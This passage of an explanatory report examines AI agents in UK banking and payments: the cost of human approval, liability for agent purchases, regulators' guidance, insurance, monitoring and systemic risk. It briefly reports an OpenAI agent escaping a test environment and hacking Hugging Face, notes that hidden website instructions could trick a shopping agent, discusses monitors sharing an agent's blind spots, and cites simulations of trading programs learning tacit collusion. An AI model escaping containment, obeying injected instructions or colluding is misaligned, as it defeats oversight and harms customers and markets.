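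McKinsey's survey offers some evidence against that second response. The firms with the largest gains were more likely than others to have decided when a person must check the AI's output. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned their work processes, compared with a quarter of the rest. They were also more than three times as likely to be scaling up agents in most parts of the business, so they seem to combine wider use of agents with clearer rules for human checks. This doesn't prove that the checks help profits, because successful firms may simply be better managed, and McKinsey sells advice on redesigning work.

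A bank can also lose the benefit of clerk approval without deciding to drop it. Suppose it promises investors the savings in the last row of the clerks table and cuts the team to 13, but keeps the rule that a clerk must approve every change. If the clerks give the awkward 15% of requests the 24 minutes each one needs, they have about 21 seconds for each of the others.

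## Payments made by customers' own AI agents

Banks decide how much autonomy to give their own software, but they have less control over software their customers use, such as an AI agent on a phone that finds and buys a pair of boots. The UK Treasury wants the country to lead in these "agentic payments", in which agents "autonomously analyse, initiate, approve, and execute payments", according to the law firm Freshfields.

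### Who gains when agents pay

Card networks earn a fee on each payment, so they gain whenever an agent completes a purchase that a busy person would have abandoned. They also risk losing business if agents bypass cards, as GoCardless, which collects payments directly from bank accounts, hopes they will. According to GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* (2026), cards carry 84% of UK retail spending and cost businesses about £1.5 billion a year in fees. In the US, Morgan Stanley expects agents to handle $190 billion to $385 billion of online spending by 2030, Banker & Tradesman reports, though the wide range shows how uncertain the forecast is.

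AI companies could gain even more, because an agent that compares products also determines which ones the customer sees. Mills expects whoever controls the agent to gain market power, and lists paid placement and exclusive partnerships among the ways to profit from it. About 9 million UK adults already ask general-purpose AI apps financial questions.

Banks fear losing customers' attention and savings. According to Mills, £300 billion of UK savings is in low-interest accounts. If agents moved all of it to accounts paying one percentage point more, savers would gain £3 billion a year, mostly at the banks' expense. A bank can respond by offering its own agent, but it has little reason to let that agent recommend a rival.

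Customers are less eager than any of these companies. In Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 UK adults, 36% said they would use an AI that only recommends what to do with their money, 30% would use one that asks before each action, and 20% would use one that acts alone within goals they have set. Mills cites the last figure as one in five adults being open to AI making decisions for them.

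That overstates the demand for agents that pay. Only 4% said they would definitely use an AI that acts alone, while 41% said they definitely would not. An agent managing customers' accounts would need real-time access to their banking data, which 13% would give. Support for letting an AI act alone fell to 16% for moving money between the customer's own accounts. The survey did not cover shopping.

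Customers also care about different benefits when an AI has more autonomy. Saving time was the benefit most closely linked to wanting an AI that makes recommendations, but it ranked seventh out of eight for an AI that acts alone. For the latter, less stress, fewer mistakes and protection from scams ranked highest. A company that wants customers to delegate more may therefore gain more by promising refunds than by building a faster agent.

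### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy waterproof walking boots for up to £200. The agent turns her request into a payment mandate, which records what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and when the permission ends. The agent also receives a credential, usually a token that stands in for her card number and works only for that agent. If she changes her mind, the card company can cancel the token without replacing her card.

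The shop checks that it recognises the agent, and the agent pays with the token. The customer's bank then scores the payment in a fraction of a second, as it does for other card payments. If the bank approves it, the shop usually receives the money within a few days. If she later complains, the companies involved can compare the purchase with the mandate.

The best-known schemes, all announced in 2025, record the customer's permission in different ways. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed mandates. If the customer is present, the shop signs the final basket to confirm the items and price, and then she signs it. If she is away, she signs her conditions in advance. In the first published version, these could include a list of permitted shops or products, a requirement that the shop accept returns, and an expiry date. By default, she still had to confirm the final basket.

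Mastercard's Agent Pay uses tokens that link a card to a registered agent and to the customer's limits. Visa's Intelligent Commerce also uses tokens, and it sends the customer's instructions to Visa so that Visa can compare them with the purchase. Under Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature to see whether Visa recognises the agent.

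Software can easily check a price limit, but checking that the agent bought the right boots is harder. The bank normally sees only the shop's name and the amount, so it can tell that £180 is within the £200 limit but not whether the boots are waterproof. If the agent leaves out "waterproof" when it writes the mandate and the customer signs without noticing, every record will match even if she gets the wrong boots.

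### What is in live use

Mills found in July 2026 that Visa and Mastercard were still piloting agent payments. The largest figure for live use comes from China, where Mills says the payment company Alipay handled 120 million agent-initiated transactions for 100 million users in one week of February 2026. Mills gives no source for the figure. If it is right, most of those users made only one payment that week. The total also doesn't show how many payments users confirmed themselves.

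GoCardless says it collected the UK's first live agent payment between bank accounts in September 2026, for the food-bank charity Trussell. The company's *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes the process, in which a donor asks an agent how the charity would use the money, sets up a regular donation by Direct Debit with the agent's help, and confirms it in a checkout inside the chat.

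The donor is still an approver on Mills's scale, so the agent saves her some effort but can't spend her money without her approval. GoCardless has since added one-off payments, but it doesn't say how many donations the agent has collected. The FCA, which oversaw the trial, plans to publish its evaluation in early 2027.

### Telling a customer's agent from a criminal's

Many fraud systems treat automation as a sign of crime. Sheryl Shinn of Hometown Financial Group told Banker & Tradesman that such tools examine typing rhythm and mouse movements, and block transactions that appear to come from a bot. A customer's AI agent may look just like the bots these tools were built to stop.

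Suppose a bank sees 1,000 bot-like payments a day, of which 900 are fraudulent, and blocks them all. Customers then start using agents, which add 20,000 legitimate payments a day, so only 4.3% of bot-like payments are now fraudulent. If a missed fraud still costs £500 and a wrongly blocked payment £20, blocking is cheaper whenever more than 3.8% of payments are fraudulent. The bank would therefore keep blocking them all, stopping 20,100 legitimate payments a day to catch 900 fraudulent ones. Allowing them would become cheaper only once agents made more than about 22,400 legitimate payments a day, and customers may give up on agents before then if banks keep blocking them.

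A reliable credential would solve most of this problem. If 95% of legitimate agents carried one and only 1% of fraudsters obtained one, about one in 2,100 payments with a credential would be fraudulent, so the bank could let them through. The bank could keep blocking bot-like payments without a credential, 45% of which would be fraudulent.

The UK has no such system for agents in general and no register of the companies that operate them. Mills says the standards that card networks and technology companies are developing don't work together. A small bank or shop might therefore have to support several of them.

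Banks can also compare what an agent declares about itself with its behaviour, device and network. Biometric Update's *Feedzai adds AI agent detection to digital banking fraud prevention* describes a Feedzai product that does this. Feedzai says banks using it caught 44% more fraud in their riskiest sessions without more false positives, and made 6,000 fewer unnecessary identity checks per million logins. Neither figure measures how often the product mistakes a customer's agent for a criminal's.

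Even a perfect credential would only identify the agent. A thief who takes over a customer's account might be able to authorise an agent of his own. A dishonest website could also hide instructions in its text that trick a genuine agent into buying something. The credential, device and price would all look normal, so the bank would have little reason to stop the payment.

### Who pays for the wrong boots

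If the agent spends £180 on boots that aren't waterproof, the customer's best remedy is usually to return them. UK shoppers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, although they may have to pay the postage. Who bears the loss matters more if she notices the mistake too late, or if the agent has bought something she can't return, such as a personalised gift.

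Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank normally has to refund a payment the customer did not authorise. If she gave the agent permission to spend up to £200, the bank can argue that she authorised the payment. The regulations don't mention AI agents, so the answers below are only the most likely ones.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The shop sent different boots from those the agent ordered | The shop |
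| The agent chose the wrong boots but stayed within its limits | The customer |
| The agent spent more than the customer had allowed | Unclear; the bank, if she had not authorised the payment |
| A criminal paid with her stolen token | The bank, unless she was grossly negligent |

The rule on reimbursing scam victims doesn't help the customer, because it covers only bank transfers and she paid by card. The case is harder to decide if a website manipulated her agent, because she allowed the agent to pay but never agreed to that purchase.

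Mills suggests that liability could depend on who supplies the agent. If the bank supplies it, the bank could be liable. If customers choose an independent agent, they could be liable for the agent's choice of product, and the company providing the product would be liable for delivering it properly. An AI company whose app arranges the purchase could be liable for its part. Customers would then have more protection with a bank's agent, though an independent one might find them better deals.

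However, 44% of people in a YouGov survey that GoCardless commissioned said the company providing the agent should put a payment mistake right. Many people also overestimate their existing protection. When Yonder/FCA asked people what they could do if a general-purpose AI tool gave them bad investment advice, only 40% knew they had no formal route to compensation.

Daniel Hartman, a banking lawyer, told Banker & Tradesman that community banks worry customers will turn to them even when the banks aren't liable. A bank may then refund the £180 to keep the customer, so it has a reason to restrict agents even if it would win the legal argument.

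### How liability limits the permission

Companies that profit from AI agents don't all want customers to give the agents the same freedom. Suppose a customer who has to confirm each £180 purchase abandons one in ten but catches every mistake. Her bank earns 0.2% of the price, the UK cap on its fee for most debit-card purchases, and the AI company earns an illustrative 2% commission.

| Company | Average income lost by asking for confirmation | Error rate that makes asking worthwhile, if the company refunds mistakes |
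|---|---|---|
| Bank | 3.6p per purchase | 1 in 5,000 |
| AI company | 36p per purchase | 1 in 500 |

If the bank has to refund mistakes, it should insist on confirmation unless the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 5,000 purchases. An AI company that bears no losses has no reason to ask for confirmation unless mistakes drive customers away. Making the AI company pay for mistakes would give it a reason to improve the agent. In this example, it would need to ask for confirmation only if the agent made more than one mistake in 500 purchases, which is ten times the bank's threshold.

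This also explains why a bank or AI company might limit an agent to certain shops. If shops took back nine out of ten wrong purchases for a full refund, the error rates in the table would rise to one in 500 for the bank and one in 50 for the AI company. But a list of approved shops could favour those that pay to be on it and exclude small ones that have no deal with the AI company. A spending cap is fairer to small shops and prevents a single mistake from costing thousands, though it doesn't make mistakes rarer.

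Unclear liability also encourages firms to ask for confirmation. Mills argues that a firm that can't tell who would bear a loss caused by another company's agent will probably ask the customer to confirm each step herself. Her agent could then search for boots but would need her confirmation to pay for them.

### The framework UK regulators are planning

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) doesn't settle who should pay. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept its payments and what liabilities they would take on. A cautious bank could reasonably refuse such payments.

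The FCA has also said it will work with industry, other regulators and AI companies to develop a trusted framework for agentic finance, Legal 500 reports. The framework is meant to cover agents' identity, the authority customers delegate to them, accountability, and how agents carry out transactions. Mills had recommended minimum requirements for mandates, including their limits and how customers can cancel them. He prefers to build these requirements into Open Finance, a planned system for sharing financial data with the customer's permission, but acknowledges that agents may spread before it is ready.

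The law may also change. In *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed in October 2026, HM Treasury asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. According to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026), the government has already decided to revoke the detailed rules on strong customer authentication, which require two proofs of identity for many payments, and the FCA will write more flexible ones. That could help agents, which can't supply a customer's fingerprint, but banks would have more reason to add their own checks if a required one were removed without settling who pays for mistakes.

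The Treasury has also proposed a right of access to bank accounts for variable recurring payments, where the amount can change within limits that the customer sets. An agent could then pay an electricity bill of up to £150 a month without asking each time. In *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026), GoCardless expects people to delegate bills sooner than one-off purchases, because a Direct Debit already works in much the same way. GoCardless earns money from such payments, but its argument is plausible, since an agent that can pay only one electricity company can go wrong in far fewer ways than one shopping for boots.

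## Rules, accountability and insurance that limit autonomy

Unclear liability makes banks cautious about their customers' agents. With their own agents, banks also have to consider regulators, data-protection law and insurers, which mostly discourage autonomy by making a mistake more expensive if no person approved the action. In the address-change example, letting the agent complete most changes alone saved about £410,000 a year compared with having clerks approve every one. The bank would keep the clerks if these pressures added more than that to the expected annual cost of letting the agent act alone.

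### The Financial Stability Board's advice on agents

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published in June, set out 12 practices for financial firms. It suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for any step outside the scope people had given an agent. For payments, its suggestions included human approval or a second authorisation above a set value, and preventing agents from using payment systems directly.

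The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that it calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that oversight should depend on each system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Those five factors were already in the June draft, so the final version makes the advice more specific but keeps the same general approach.

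A trigger is a condition the firm sets in advance for when an agent must ask a person. For example, a bank might let an agent pay refunds of up to £100 but make it ask if the refund is larger, if the customer changed her bank details that week, or if the agent needs a tool it has not used before. Triggers are cruder than the review band because they don't use the probability that a refund is wrong, but this makes them practical for agents, whose error rates a bank often doesn't know.

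The FSB also dropped its advice that firms adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS, the FSB also says an agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A clerk who has handled a thousand refunds correctly has earned a higher limit, but an agent with the same record may behave differently after its supplier updates the model.

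Some regulators have stopped comparing AI to employees, but Kate Jones, who heads the forum through which four UK regulators coordinate their digital work, suggests governing it as a "digital workforce", according to Mondaq's *AI Governance*. She uses the phrase to stress that the firm remains responsible for the work. She also warns that somebody who can do a task may not be able to supervise an AI doing it, so a bank can't assume its best clerks will be good at approving an AI's work.

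The guidance doesn't bind firms. The FSB describes it as a menu of practices, not an international standard, and can't fine a bank that ignores it. But national supervisors are likely to draw on it, according to *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden's summary of the draft. Suppose a supervisor could make the bank suspend its agent and recheck past changes, at a cost of £3 million, and that ignoring the guidance raises the yearly chance of this from 2% to 10%. The bank's expected cost then rises by £240,000 a year, more than half of what it saves by dropping approval.

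### Managers who answer for the system

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, named executives are responsible for particular parts of a financial firm. Regulators can fine or ban an executive if the firm breaks a rule in her area and they can show she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

An executive who might lose her career can be more cautious than the bank's owners would like. Suppose that dropping approval for address changes would save the bank £410,000 and raise her bonus by £5,000, while a failure followed by a penalty would cost her £400,000 in fines and lost earnings. The bank's saving affects her decision only through the bonus, so she is financially better off keeping the approval step if she thinks dropping it adds more than a 1.25% chance of such a penalty.

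In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready for the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system. After the move, many customers couldn't use their accounts. The case didn't involve an AI agent, but an executive who switches on a supplier's agent and relies on the supplier's assurances would be taking a similar risk.

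In October 2026, the FCA set out its expectations in 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. Senior managers don't need to be technical experts, but they must understand a system well enough to challenge how their staff use it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Well-run firms also define in advance when a system must pass a case to a person, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports.

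Some firms began using AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. Staff had no clear way to escalate problems, and adding controls later left gaps in accountability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) points out that a firm can't pass its responsibility to a supplier or a model.

The FCA added no new rules, and its examples leave a lot to judgement. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle: AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, complains that the examples reveal little about what regulators expect. That uncertainty probably favours human approval, because an executive can more easily show an investigator that a clerk signed off every change than that an error rate of one in 640 was reasonable.

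But an approval step that nobody takes seriously may not protect her. The FCA says oversight must be meaningful and warns firms against relying too much on a person to catch a system's mistakes. If clerks keep rejecting the same kind of change, the firm should consider fixing the agent or changing how it is used.

### Reporting failures and near misses

The FCA also said in October that its existing rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) notes that the regulator wants continuous assurance for agents, so a single test before launch won't be enough.

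Reporting makes mistakes more expensive because regulators hear about more of them. The effect depends largely on what counts as a near miss. Suppose the address agent prepares 5,100 routine changes a week and gets one in 640 wrong, or about eight. If a bank's clerks catch seven of them, it has seven records of near misses. A bank that lets the agent act alone has eight wrong addresses and may have no records until customers complain. If regulators judged banks by the number of reports, the more careful bank would look worse.

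A single wrong address is probably too minor to report, but the same problem arises with larger mistakes. Russell (2026), in *The biggest obstacle to safer AI is embarrassment*, says firms may be reluctant to admit that their AI went wrong, and cites aviation as an industry that benefits from sharing near misses. Regulators could reduce that reluctance by treating a prompt report as evidence of good supervision and penalising concealment more heavily than the mistake.

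### US guidance and the EU's AI Act

US banks work under guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the guidance in 2011 and, together with the FDIC, replaced it in April 2026. The principles include having a model tested by people who did not build it and comparing its predictions with what later happens. These checks work well for fraud scores.

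The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A US bank therefore has more detailed guidance for a fraud model that only produces a score than for an agent that can act on customers' accounts. Supervisors can still object to unsafe practices, but the bank's managers have no agreed list of tests to point to if an agent fails. This may lead a cautious bank to keep the approval step.

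The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A bank's fraud model can therefore block a payment without meeting the high-risk requirements, which would apply to a model that helps refuse loans. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a bank that reused its fraud score to set credit limits would probably lose the exemption for that use.

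The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. A firm that breaches the requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Even for credit scoring, the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must have the training and authority to do so. Monitoring can meet that standard if the monitors can intervene in practice.

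### When a customer can ask for a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally bars firms from using software alone to make decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person put their case to a human and challenge the decision.

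Refusing a loan clearly has a significant effect on the customer, and closing a bank account probably does too. Blocking one card payment for an hour probably doesn't, though it could if the payment was for urgent medicine. The regulation's preamble mentions that a law may authorise fraud monitoring, so a bank may have a good defence even when a block has serious effects.

Having an employee approve a decision doesn't necessarily exempt it from the EU's limits on automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. A bank whose staff accept nearly every recommendation could pay for human approval and still be subject to those limits.

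The UK relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets firms automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, as long as they tell the customer and offer human review on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

Reviewing refusals only when customers ask takes much less staff time than having a person approve each one in advance. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year, customers challenge 3% of the refusals, and a person needs 30 minutes to check each one. Checking every refusal would take 5,000 hours, while checking only those challenged would take 150. The right to human review therefore does little to stop a lender from automating refusals. It also does little for customers who don't realise that their refusal was wrong.

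### What insurers exclude and what they ask for

Insurance can make autonomy look cheaper than it is. Suppose that letting an AI system change customers' addresses without a clerk's approval adds a 5% yearly chance of a £10 million loss, because thieves might redirect thousands of bank cards before anybody notices. The expected cost is £500,000 a year, so a bank without insurance should keep its clerks if they cost less than that.

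Now suppose a policy covers everything above the first £1 million and costs the same with or without approval. The bank's expected loss is then only £50,000, so dropping approval leaves it £360,000 better off at the insurer's expense. The insurer can prevent this by excluding such losses, by raising the premium by at least £450,000, or by making approval a condition of cover.

Some insurers have chosen to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they matter less to banks than they may seem to. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. It would remove cover for claims arising from almost any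 use of AI, potentially including a customer's lawsuit over an AI agent's mistake.

Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re covers losses when a model performs worse than promised, and Armilla offers similar policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These insurers need to measure a model's performance before they can set a price, so affordable cover will probably be available for narrow models before it is available for agents.

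Cyber insurers can push firms toward more autonomy. They commonly ask whether a firm uses multi-factor authentication and software that continuously checks computers for signs of attack. This software can often isolate a laptop too, but an insurer that requires detection doesn't necessarily require the software to isolate computers without approval. An insurer that covers ransomware attacks still benefits from fast containment, and it may pay nothing when the software wrongly disconnects a server, unless the policy covers that kind of interruption.

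The FCA recommends that firms consider cyber insurance, according to Mondaq. A bank that buys it should check whether the policy covers damage caused by its own AI agents as well as by attackers. If an agent deletes customer records while following a badly written instruction, the insurer may not count that as a cyberattack.

### After the July incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CNA reports that this and other incidents increased policymakers' concern that AI systems could get around their safeguards. The FSB strengthened its advice on agents three months later, but the reasons it gave were comments on its draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the particular risks that agents pose. Before the incident, it had already suggested approval for high-risk actions, so the incidents probably added urgency to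 a change already under way.

When the FCA announced its plans in October, its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said that near-miss reporting for agents was "becoming a national security priority", according to Legal 500. Later that month, four UK regulators, including the FCA, said that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. A bank therefore can't excuse a loss by saying that the agent went beyond its instructions.

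There is less evidence that buyers have changed their behaviour. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey, firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for 81% of their highly material external systems. Firms have less reason to trust those assurances if a leading developer can lose control of an agent in its own test environment. The FCA suggests contracts that give firms notice of model changes, so a bank would at least know when to repeat its tests. In November UK Finance, the banks' trade body, listed the oversight of agents among six main challenges for the industry.

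### The case against approving every step

Banks have a strong objection to human approval at every step, because waiting for approvals can make an agent slower than a human investigator. Suppose an investigator can check a money-laundering alert by hand in 15 minutes, while an agent needs 20 steps and three minutes of computing. If someone has to approve each step and takes five minutes on average to respond, the agent's investigation takes 103 minutes.

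More approvals may not make the work safer. A person who sees one step at a time can't easily tell what the whole plan will lead to, and someone who approves hundreds of harmless searches may stop reading them, as happened with some alert closures. If the bank doubles its agents, it has to double its approvers or let the queue grow. A payment that must finish within ten seconds leaves no time for even one approval.

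In PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026), Mudit Gupta of the consulting firm EY says most banking leaders believe they could move faster with agents if governance were not seen as a constraint. Gupta himself argues that governance is what lets firms use agents on a large scale. In the same article, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, concedes that legislation "will never keep up" and that traditional rule-making no longer works in some areas.

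The objection holds for approval at every step, which neither the FSB nor the FCA asks for. The FSB's draft suggested approving every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in health-insurance claims. For other uses it listed lighter arrangements, including people who step in only when necessary and AI that monitors other AI. It is harder to say whether these arrangements catch the mistakes that approval would have caught.

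Requiring approval only for high-stakes actions saves the most time, but several low-stakes actions can add up to a high-stakes one. A bank might let an agent change a customer's address, order a replacement card and raise the spending limit, each without approval. Together, these actions let a thief collect the card and spend the money. The bank can require approval for that combination if somebody has thought of it. It also needs separate software to enforce that requirement, because an agent that misunderstands a task may misjudge how risky it is.

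Limits on transaction amounts don't depend on the agent's judgement, and if they also apply to running totals, they cap the financial loss even when nobody understands what went wrong. But they don't stop an agent from closing the wrong account or sending one customer's records to another.

Sampling can reveal problems that no one thought to write a trigger for, but it finds them late. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets five wrong, a random 5% sample will include at least one of them on only 23% of days. Over five days, the chance rises to 72%. That may be soon enough for a misfiled document, which staff can move back, but a payment to a criminal will already be gone.

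Automated monitoring can check every action immediately, but the monitor may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and a monitor catches 90% of those it can recognise. Ten get through if it can recognise them all, but 55 get through if half come from a flaw that both systems share, because the monitor misses all 50 of those and five of the rest. The FSB suggests looking for unusual patterns in the tools and records an agent uses. This could help because a monitor can detect that an agent has opened 10,000 customer files without identifying the reason.

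A monitor is also of limited use unless somebody can stop the agent. The Bank of England has raised the need for kill switches to protect markets, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, and the FSB's draft included them for individual firms. But once the agent is stopped, staff have to do its work. If the bank in the address-change example has cut its team from 40 clerks to 13, the remaining clerks can handle about 1,950 of the 6,000 weekly requests by hand. Each week the agent is off, another 4,050 customers are left waiting, and the bank will be under pressure to switch it back on before anyone has found the fault.

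## Risks to the whole financial system

If a bank has to stop a faulty AI agent, some of its customers can use another bank until staff catch up, unless the other banks' agents failed on the same day. This could happen if the banks share a supplier. A bank has little reason to plan for it, because using the same supplier as other banks doesn't necessarily make its own agent more likely to fail.

In a hypothetical group of 20 banks, each has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure every year. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks have one in the same year is about 1 in 730,000. If all 20 depend on one supplier whose failure is the only possible cause, each bank's own risk is still 1%, but the chance that five or more have a failure in the same year rises to 1%, because the supplier's failure affects all 20 at once.

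If 20 banks each have a 1% chance of a failure in a given year, at least one has a failure in 18% of years when failures are independent, compared with 1% of years when all the banks share a supplier. But 20 failures at once can do far more than 20 times the harm of one, because customers have no working bank to turn to. If one failure costs the country £10 million and 20 together cost £2 billion, independent failures cost about £2 million a year on average and shared ones £20 million. If the common supplier is £300,000 a year cheaper for each bank, all 20 would choose it, saving £6 million a year between them but adding £18 million a year to the expected damage. Unlike in the two-bank game, this can happen even if the banks don't compete with each other.

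Even if only a tenth of each bank's 1% risk of failure comes from the common supplier, the chance of five or more failures in a year is about 1 in 1,000.

### How far firms share suppliers

UK firms depend more on outside suppliers than they did two years ago. The 2026 figures below come from the Bank of England and FCA's survey, as reported by Lewis Silkin. The 2024 figures come from the Bank of England's previous survey and from Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

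| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material AI systems supplied by third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest providers' share of cloud relationships | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest providers' share of model relationships | 44% | 54% |

Some of the increase may reflect changes in who answered the survey and what it asked. Firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly material in 2026, so the 53% amounts to roughly 4% of all systems.

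None of the four rows measures autonomy. The first two measure the amount of AI that firms buy, not how many sellers they buy it from. The last two measure concentration as a share of the relationships that firms reported, not as a share of firms. If 100 firms each named two cloud providers, 158 of the 200 relationships would be with the three largest providers, but the number of firms using at least one of those three could be anywhere from 79 to 100.

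The figures may also understate how much banks depend on outside providers of language models. Two suppliers that look independent may run their products on the same model, and an agent that a bank built itself may send every request to a model rented from another company.

An outage would do more harm if firms couldn't switch suppliers. Many told the regulators that their cloud providers were highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan, according to Lewis Silkin. Only 24% claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. Suppliers can also change a model at short notice. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a forum for regulators and industry called this a possible source of correlated risk.

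The UK Treasury has designated four companies as critical third parties, which Wraight lists as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The designation puts the resilience of their services to the financial system under regulators' oversight, which was due to start in July 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, although Google and Microsoft supply AI models as well as computing. Of the firms surveyed, 40% rate critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect to within one to three years.

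### Systems that react alike

Agents can cause problems together even if no supplier fails. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading agents could amplify price swings in stressed markets if they respond similarly to the same triggers. Her warning was about trading, but the same problem could arise in payments and savings.

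After a report that hackers had broken into a payroll company, several banks' fraud systems might block the company's payments at the same time. Each bank would be acting sensibly, since a missed fraud costs it far more than a wrong block, but employees at thousands of firms would go unpaid.

Savings could move even faster. A bank might have £10 billion of savings, £2 billion of it managed by customers' own agents, and be able to pay out £1.5 billion in a day. If the agents follow different rules and withdraw the money over ten working days, the bank pays out £200 million a day and survives. If they share a rule, such as withdrawing when the bank's share price falls by 20%, they may request all £2 billion within minutes, which is more than the bank can pay out that day. UK banks are allowed to delay a transfer because they suspect fraud, but not because they are short of cash. Deposit insurance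 gives most savers little reason to join a run, but an agent instructed to avoid any interruption might still withdraw their money. Asking each customer to confirm would slow the withdrawals, because some customers would be asleep or at work.

According to the Bank of England's minutes, members of the forum thought that speed, autonomy and shared weak points could lead to correlated failures even where the underlying models differ. For example, two agents from rival developers might both rely on the same faulty price feed.

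### Systems that react to one another

AI agents with nothing in common can still trigger each other's sales. When one fund's agent sells, the price may fall enough to breach another fund's loss limit, and that fund's agent then sells too. If every 1% fall causes enough selling for a further 0.5% fall, an initial drop of 1% grows to 2%. If it causes a further 0.8% fall, the total is 5%. If it causes a further fall of 1% or more, the price keeps falling until somebody starts buying or the exchange stops trading.

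Autonomy shortens each round of selling. If every 1% fall in prices triggers sales that cause a further 0.8% fall, an initial 1% fall grows to 5%, and about nine-tenths of that drop happens in the first ten rounds. Those rounds might take most of a day if people approve each sale, or ten seconds if agents sell on their own.

Systems that react to one another can also learn to cooperate. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at £100 is really worth £105, and every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by £1. If they compete, each buys about 1,667 shares, the price reaches £103.33, and each makes £2,778 (assuming they pay the final price for every share). If each buys only 1,250, the price stops at £102.50 and each makes £3,125. Either could then make £3,516 by buying 1,875 while the other still bought 1,250, so they will keep cooperating only if something discourages cheating.

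In simulations from the Wharton School, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that trading programs could learn this restraint by trial and error, without agreement, communication or intent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes two ways this happened. In one, the programs punished a rival that traded too aggressively, which worked only when prices were not too efficient and the information gap between traders was not too large.

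The other way, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", came from learning biases the programs shared, and it persisted even in efficient markets. A program might try a large order, lose money through bad luck, and stop placing large orders. If its rivals learn by the same method, they may all trade too cautiously, with the same result as a cartel.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, measured how quickly and reliably algorithms can learn to collude, though for firms setting product prices rather than for traders. Two simulated firms with identical costs repeatedly set prices using algorithms that saw only market prices and their own profits. The algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, they learned to punish a one-round price cut severely enough to make it unprofitable.

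Fifty thousand rounds would take 137 years at one price change a day but only 14 hours at one a second, so this kind of learning is much more feasible in fast markets. Real markets also change while the programs learn, with new competitors and news that the simulation left out. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites simulations by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, settled on a wider gap between their buying and selling prices than competition would produce.

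Collusion like this makes trading more expensive and prices less accurate, which harms investors but isn't a crisis. It is also hard to police because there are no messages between the firms for an investigator to find.

### Do AI agents herd?

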